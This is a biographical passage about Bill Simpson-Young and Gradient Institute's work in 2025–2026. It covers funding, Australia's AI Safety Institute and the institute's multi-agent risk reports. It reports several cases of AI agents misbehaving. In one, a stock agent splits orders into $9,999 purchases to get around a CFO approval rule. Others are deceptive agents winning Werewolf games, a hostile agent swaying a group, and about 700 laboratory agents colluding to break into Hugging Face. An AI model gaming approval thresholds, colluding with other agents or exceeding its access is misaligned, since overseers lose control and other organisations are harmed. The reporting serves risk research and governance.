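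Gradient Institute also had an interest in the outcome, since it hoped to collaborate with the new body. Repeated submissions and a trip to Canberra to argue for a new public body are lobbying in the ordinary sense, even if the cause is good. In his letter introducing the institute's account of the campaign, Simpson-Young wrote that the institute worked "at a deliberate distance from lobbying", though he may have meant lobbying by industry.

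The size and independence of the Australian AI Safety Institute soon drew criticism. Chaney (2025), an independent member of parliament, had asked for an independent, well-resourced institute. The government put it inside the industry department with $29.9 million over four years, or about $7.5 million a year. Dudley-Nicholson reports in *AI on a budget* that Canada's institute has $50 million over five years and the UK's has $120 million a year. At a Senate hearing in 2026, Pocock also asked why the government had not publicly announced that it had appointed Kate Conroy, previously the air force's AI lead, as a general manager. Ayres replied that the British and Canadian institutes also sat inside government departments, and that Australia's would "get stronger and better over time".

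## Leading Gradient Institute in 2025 and 2026

By the time the Australian AI Safety Institute opened in 2026, Simpson-Young had been running Gradient Institute for seven years. He is listed as chief executive on the institute's *Our Team* page and signed the letter in its 2025 impact report, published in 2026, as chief executive. The institute is a registered charity. Its team page names nine staff, including Simpson-Young, but omits Emily Low, whose arrival the institute has announced, and Dustin Venini, a co-author of its latest major report. The organisation is therefore only slightly bigger than in 2020, when it had eight full-time-equivalent staff.

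### A change of purpose

An older biography of Simpson-Young gives Gradient Institute's purpose as "progressing the research, design, development and adoption of ethical AI systems". The institute now says its job is to help society "understand, steer and respond to AI". It wants people to have "calibrated trust", meaning that they trust AI as much as the evidence warrants. This broadens the institute's aim, which mainly concerned people who build AI, to include the ministers, executives and members of the public who have to decide what to do with it.

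One likely reason is that the institute now has less access to the people who design the models. In 2018 an Australian bank or insurer might train a model on its own records, and the institute could help to change the design. Many organisations now buy access to general-purpose models from overseas companies and can choose only how to use them. The older language remains in places, including the team page, where the institute still looks forward to a world in which ethics are "an integral part" of machine learning.

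In his letter, Simpson-Young argued that understanding of AI lags behind its capabilities, and wrote that the gap "seems to be widening". Governments had published national AI strategies during 2025, and organisations had appointed chief AI officers, hired consultants and signed deals with model developers. He accepted that institutions were taking AI seriously, but doubted that they understood it well enough to govern it. Elsewhere in the report, Gradient Institute states without qualification that the gap is widening. It offers no measurement in either place, and the claim supports demand for the research, advice and training that the institute provides. The claim is still plausible, since models were changing within months and few boards or government departments learn that quickly.

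The institute also blames competition and political pressure for pushing people into quick decisions. Even a manager who understands a product's flaws may release it because a competitor has just released its own. So besides teaching the science, the institute helps design rules and structures that require or reward attention to it.

Gradient Institute also teaches through its newsletter. *Your June 2026 Gradient Brief* (2026) explained that Anthropic had withdrawn its model Claude Fable 5 from all users five days after release, because the US government had ordered the company to withdraw it from non-US nationals. The newsletter advised Australian agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to plan for losing access to models that other countries control.

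By its own count, the institute ran 45 education sessions in 2025 and reached more than 4,500 people through talks and training. These are attendance figures and do not measure how much people learned.

### The Guidance for AI Adoption

In July 2025 the National AI Centre, part of the federal Department of Industry, Science and Resources, engaged Gradient Institute to help write practical advice for businesses, particularly small and medium-sized ones. The department published the advice on 21 October as *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025). Lee Hickin, who had served with Simpson-Young on the first New South Wales AI committee, led the centre at the time.

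The guidance names no individual authors. Gradient Institute says in a footnote to the impact report that it worked with the centre to develop the six practices, the introductory document *Foundations* and the templates. The centre developed the longer *Implementation practices*, with involvement from Data61, the Human Technology Institute and Gradient Institute.

*Foundations* condenses the ten guardrails of the government's 2024 Voluntary AI Safety Standard into six practices. They contain 30 actions, 13 of them for organisations that are just getting started. Suppose a company with 40 employees wants to buy software that shortlists job applicants. The practices would ask it to do the following:

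1. Decide who is accountable. A senior leader takes charge of AI across the company and writes a policy for it. Later, a specific person becomes responsible for the shortlisting software, and the company settles which problems are the supplier's.
2. Understand impacts and plan for them. The company works out whom the software might treat unfairly and gives applicants a way to challenge its decisions.
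3. Measure and manage risks. It screens each use separately, because a program that is harmless for drafting marketing emails may be risky for judging job applications.
4. Share essential information. It keeps a register of its AI systems, including any inside other software, and tells applicants that it uses AI.
5. Test and monitor. It asks the supplier for proof of testing, runs its own tests before using the software, and keeps checking afterwards.
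6. Maintain human control. Someone with the right training can override the software or shut it down, and the company can still hire people if it fails.

The second practice, a complaints channel, could reveal bias that statistical tests may miss, such as the bias involving call-centre staff in the institute's 2020 study, because complaints come from outside the company's records. But rejected applicants rarely know why the software rejected them, so the channel works only if the company also explains its decisions, as the fourth practice recommends.

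Some businesses may find it hard to get proof of testing from suppliers. A bank can make test results a condition of a large contract, but a company with 40 employees may have to accept whatever the supplier publishes. The guidance is also voluntary, and the government left mandatory guardrails out of its National AI Plan about six weeks after the guidance was released, so businesses face no penalty for ignoring the practices themselves.

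The government adopted the framework as the official AI advice on its business website, and TAFE, the public system of vocational colleges, uses it in teaching. The institute also claims to have shaped 80% of the government's AI guides for industry. That figure covers one department's guidelines from 2019 to 2025. It includes any "co-written or influenced" by the institute, according to its footnote, so the institute's contribution to a guideline could range from a chapter to a comment on a draft.

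### Several agents in one organisation

The institute's main technical reports from this period are about AI agents. An agent uses a language model to plan a step, carries it out with tools such as email or a database, checks the result and plans again. In a multi-agent system, several agents work together or affect one another.

Alistair Reid, Simon O'Callaghan, Liam Carroll and Tiberio Caetano wrote the first report, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, with funding from the industry department. Simpson-Young commented on drafts but was not an author. The report starts from the principle that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents". It is dated 29 July 2025, and the institute posted it to a preprint server in August.

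One of their invented examples is a retailer with two agents. The first has to keep products in stock, and the second has to minimise the cash tied up in unsold goods. Because a product sometimes sells out, the first agent orders enough for three months. The second delays the orders to save cash. The first starts marking every order as critical, so the second requires the chief financial officer's approval for any order above $10,000. The first then splits its large orders into purchases of $9,999.

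Both agents meet their own targets, but the company loses its bulk discounts and runs out of some products while overstocking others. Testing the stock agent alone would not reveal this problem, because that agent splits orders only in response to the other agent's approval rule.

Reid and colleagues recommended testing such a system in four stages. A company first runs the real agents in a simulated business, then in a realistic but isolated environment, then in a small pilot with extra human supervision, and finally in full operation with monitoring. Each stage exposes the company to a little more harm, and results that contradict an earlier stage are a reason to stop and investigate. The simulations need many rounds, because a short simulation might end before the agents adapt to each other. They also need many repetitions, because the same agents can act differently between runs.

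The central idea is validity, or whether a test measures what the company cares about. For example, counting friendly messages between the two retail agents would be a poor test of their cooperation. Because a simulation may also leave out something that matters in the real business, the report suggests multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor. If 2% of simulated runs end in order-splitting and the company chooses a factor of 5, it should plan for a rate of 10%.

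The choice of n is a judgement, and the calculation cannot help with a failure that never appears in simulation, because the result is zero whatever n is. For rare failures, Reid and colleagues recommended red teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail, for example by adding a faulty agent or giving the agents contradictory goals. The report does not estimate how much damage each failure would do or recommend treatments, since both depend on the business.

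Simpson-Young presented the work as help for businesses that wanted to use agents. "The path forward isn't about avoiding this technology; it's about deploying it responsibly," he said in the press release, which appears in Scoop's *Research Identifies Emerging Risks When Businesses Deploy Multiple AI Agents*. Gradient Institute calls the report the first in the world on risk methods for multi-agent systems under one organisation's control. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, a scientific assessment supported by more than 30 countries, refers to Gradient Institute's report. That reference is better evidence of the report's standing among researchers than the claim to be first.

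### Agents that no single body governs

The sequel dropped the assumption that one organisation controls every agent. The same four researchers and Dustin Venini wrote it, again with funding from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources and comments from Simpson-Young. The department released it on 10 August 2026 as the Australian AI Safety Institute's first publication.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides deployments into three tiers by how much governance the agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept shared rules. In an open environment, agents meet on the internet with no central authority, and any common standards are voluntary.

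Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent orders parts with a deadline of 1 June. The purchasing agent takes this to mean the day the parts must arrive, but the agent filling the order takes it to mean the day they must leave the warehouse. If both agents belong to the manufacturer, its managers can define "deadline", read both agents' logs and reverse the order.

If the second agent belongs to a supplier, the two companies can agree on definitions, test their agents together and set up a process for disputes. But unless they have arranged to share records, each company has only its own, which makes it harder to establish what went wrong. The agents may finish a transaction in seconds, but neither company can cancel a binding order alone, so they have to resolve any dispute through negotiation or the courts.

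In an open environment, the manufacturer may not know who is behind the other agent. Five competing quotes could come from five suppliers or from one supplier using five identities (a Sybil attack). The manufacturer can distrust every unknown agent, limit how much its own agent may spend, and deal only through services it trusts. It cannot create a reliable identity system for the whole internet, because that would take cooperation among many companies, standards bodies and governments.

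Using different models is another safeguard that weakens across the tiers. Suppose five agents check payments for fraud and each misses 10% of cases. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss the same fraud once in 100,000 cases. If they run on the same model and share its blind spots, they could all miss it once in ten. A single organisation can choose different models, but this only partly helps. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Under shared rules, a company may learn which models its partners use only if the agreement requires them to disclose it. In an open environment, it has no reliable way to check.

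Some of the evidence for the open tier comes from games. In one experiment based on Werewolf, a party game in which players try to find a hidden enemy, agents in the deceiving role won 70% of games, whereas competent human players win about equally often on either side. In another experiment, adding one persuasive hostile agent to a debate cut the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. These results show current agents can be easy to fool, but a party game is very different from a purchasing contract.

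The researchers also asked industry how it was using agents in mid-2026. Few organisations were deliberately connecting agents across their business functions, and customer-facing agents usually had narrow jobs and strict limits. A company can still enter a higher tier by accident if a customer sends an agent to a service built for people. In January 2026 Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets some Commonwealth Bank and Westpac customers authorise an agent to buy things for them.

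Later in 2026 the institute described a much more serious case. Agents inside frontier AI laboratories, each meant to work alone, had found one another through shared software and begun to cooperate. In the largest incident, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and around 700 broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Agents that one organisation had initially controlled had harmed another organisation, so even agents in the most controlled tier may not stay contained.

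In his July 2026 speech *AI Safety Forum*, assistant technology minister Andrew Charlton compared the problem to city traffic, where every driver can follow the rules and still end up in a jam. The open tier, however, has no equivalent of a road authority. The 2026 report identifies such gaps but makes no policy recommendations. This is a more cautious position than the institute took in 2023, when it asked for a body that could potentially enforce rules on frontier models.

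### Talks and advisory seats

Charlton was speaking at the Australian AI Safety Forum, held at the University of Sydney on 7 and 8 July. The forum had 329 participants and 79 speakers and was about three times the size of the first one in 2024, according to Gradient Institute's *Research & Publications*. Charlton acknowledged Caetano at the start and said the institute would present its multi-agent work later, but he did not mention Simpson-Young. Gradient Institute's event notice, *Australian AI Safety Forum 2026*, does not list any speakers, so whether Simpson-Young spoke is unconfirmed.

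The institute also holds public events called Gradient Gatherings. The 2026 programme included "What Is AI Asking of Us?" on 8 October and an evening on low-quality AI content on 18 November. The institute also announced a Gathering with Caetano and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio in conversation about AI systems that build AI. Simpson-Young has no listed role in these events.

His talks with firm dates are slightly older. Gradient Institute announced that he would speak in Canberra on 5 December 2023 about making government use of generative AI explainable and transparent. It also announced a workshop on 31 January 2024 and a panel the next day, both at the Human Technology Institute's symposium in Sydney. Gradient Institute's *Workshop at Australia's AI Leadership Summit*, which gives no year, advertises a session on moving "From AI Anxiety to Action" that he was to lead with Ali Akbari,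 the institute's director of AI practice.

According to his undated Gradient Institute biography, Simpson-Young sits on the NSW AI Review Committee and the Australian National University's Computing Advisory Board. The biography still lists the federal AI Expert Group, which has finished its work. The university seat is more likely to be current, since the institute's list of advisory work for 2025 also includes that board.

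That list covers the whole organisation and does not show who holds each seat. It includes Standards Australia's AI committees, an expert panel for the Paul Ramsay Foundation and two working groups on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The institute credits its staff with the European work, and there is no basis for attributing these positions to Simpson-Young himself.

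### Money and independence

Simpson-Young's letter describes the institute's analysis as independent. The institute sells no AI products and has no shareholders, but it takes money from companies that sell or use AI. IAG has given it grants since it was founded, and Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org, paid for its training of not-for-profits and for a public AI literacy programme that began in January 2026. The impact report does not give the amounts.

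Under the Google.org grant for not-for-profits, the institute wrote governance templates and helped three organisations try them out. Some of the templates for businesses from the government's National AI Centre grew out of that work.

IAG has other connections to the institute besides grants. Julie Batch, who spoke for the insurer at the 2018 launch, is on the institute's board, and IAG employees were among the outside reviewers of the first multi-agent report. IAG and the institute are also partners in a university research project on how to make insurance socially responsible in the age of AI.

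The institute has advised Commonwealth Bank since 2021. The impact report says that the bank ranked second in the world among banks for responsible use of AI in 2025, "with Gradient's assistance", but does not name the ranking. Both organisations are also partners in the Buy Australian AI Partnership, which the National AI Centre sponsors.

The institute says that IAG's long-term support "underpins our capacity" to do independent research. A grant can do that because it pays for work that no client has ordered. In this explanation, the institute refers to research in general and does not separately address projects that concern IAG's own business, such as the one on insurance.
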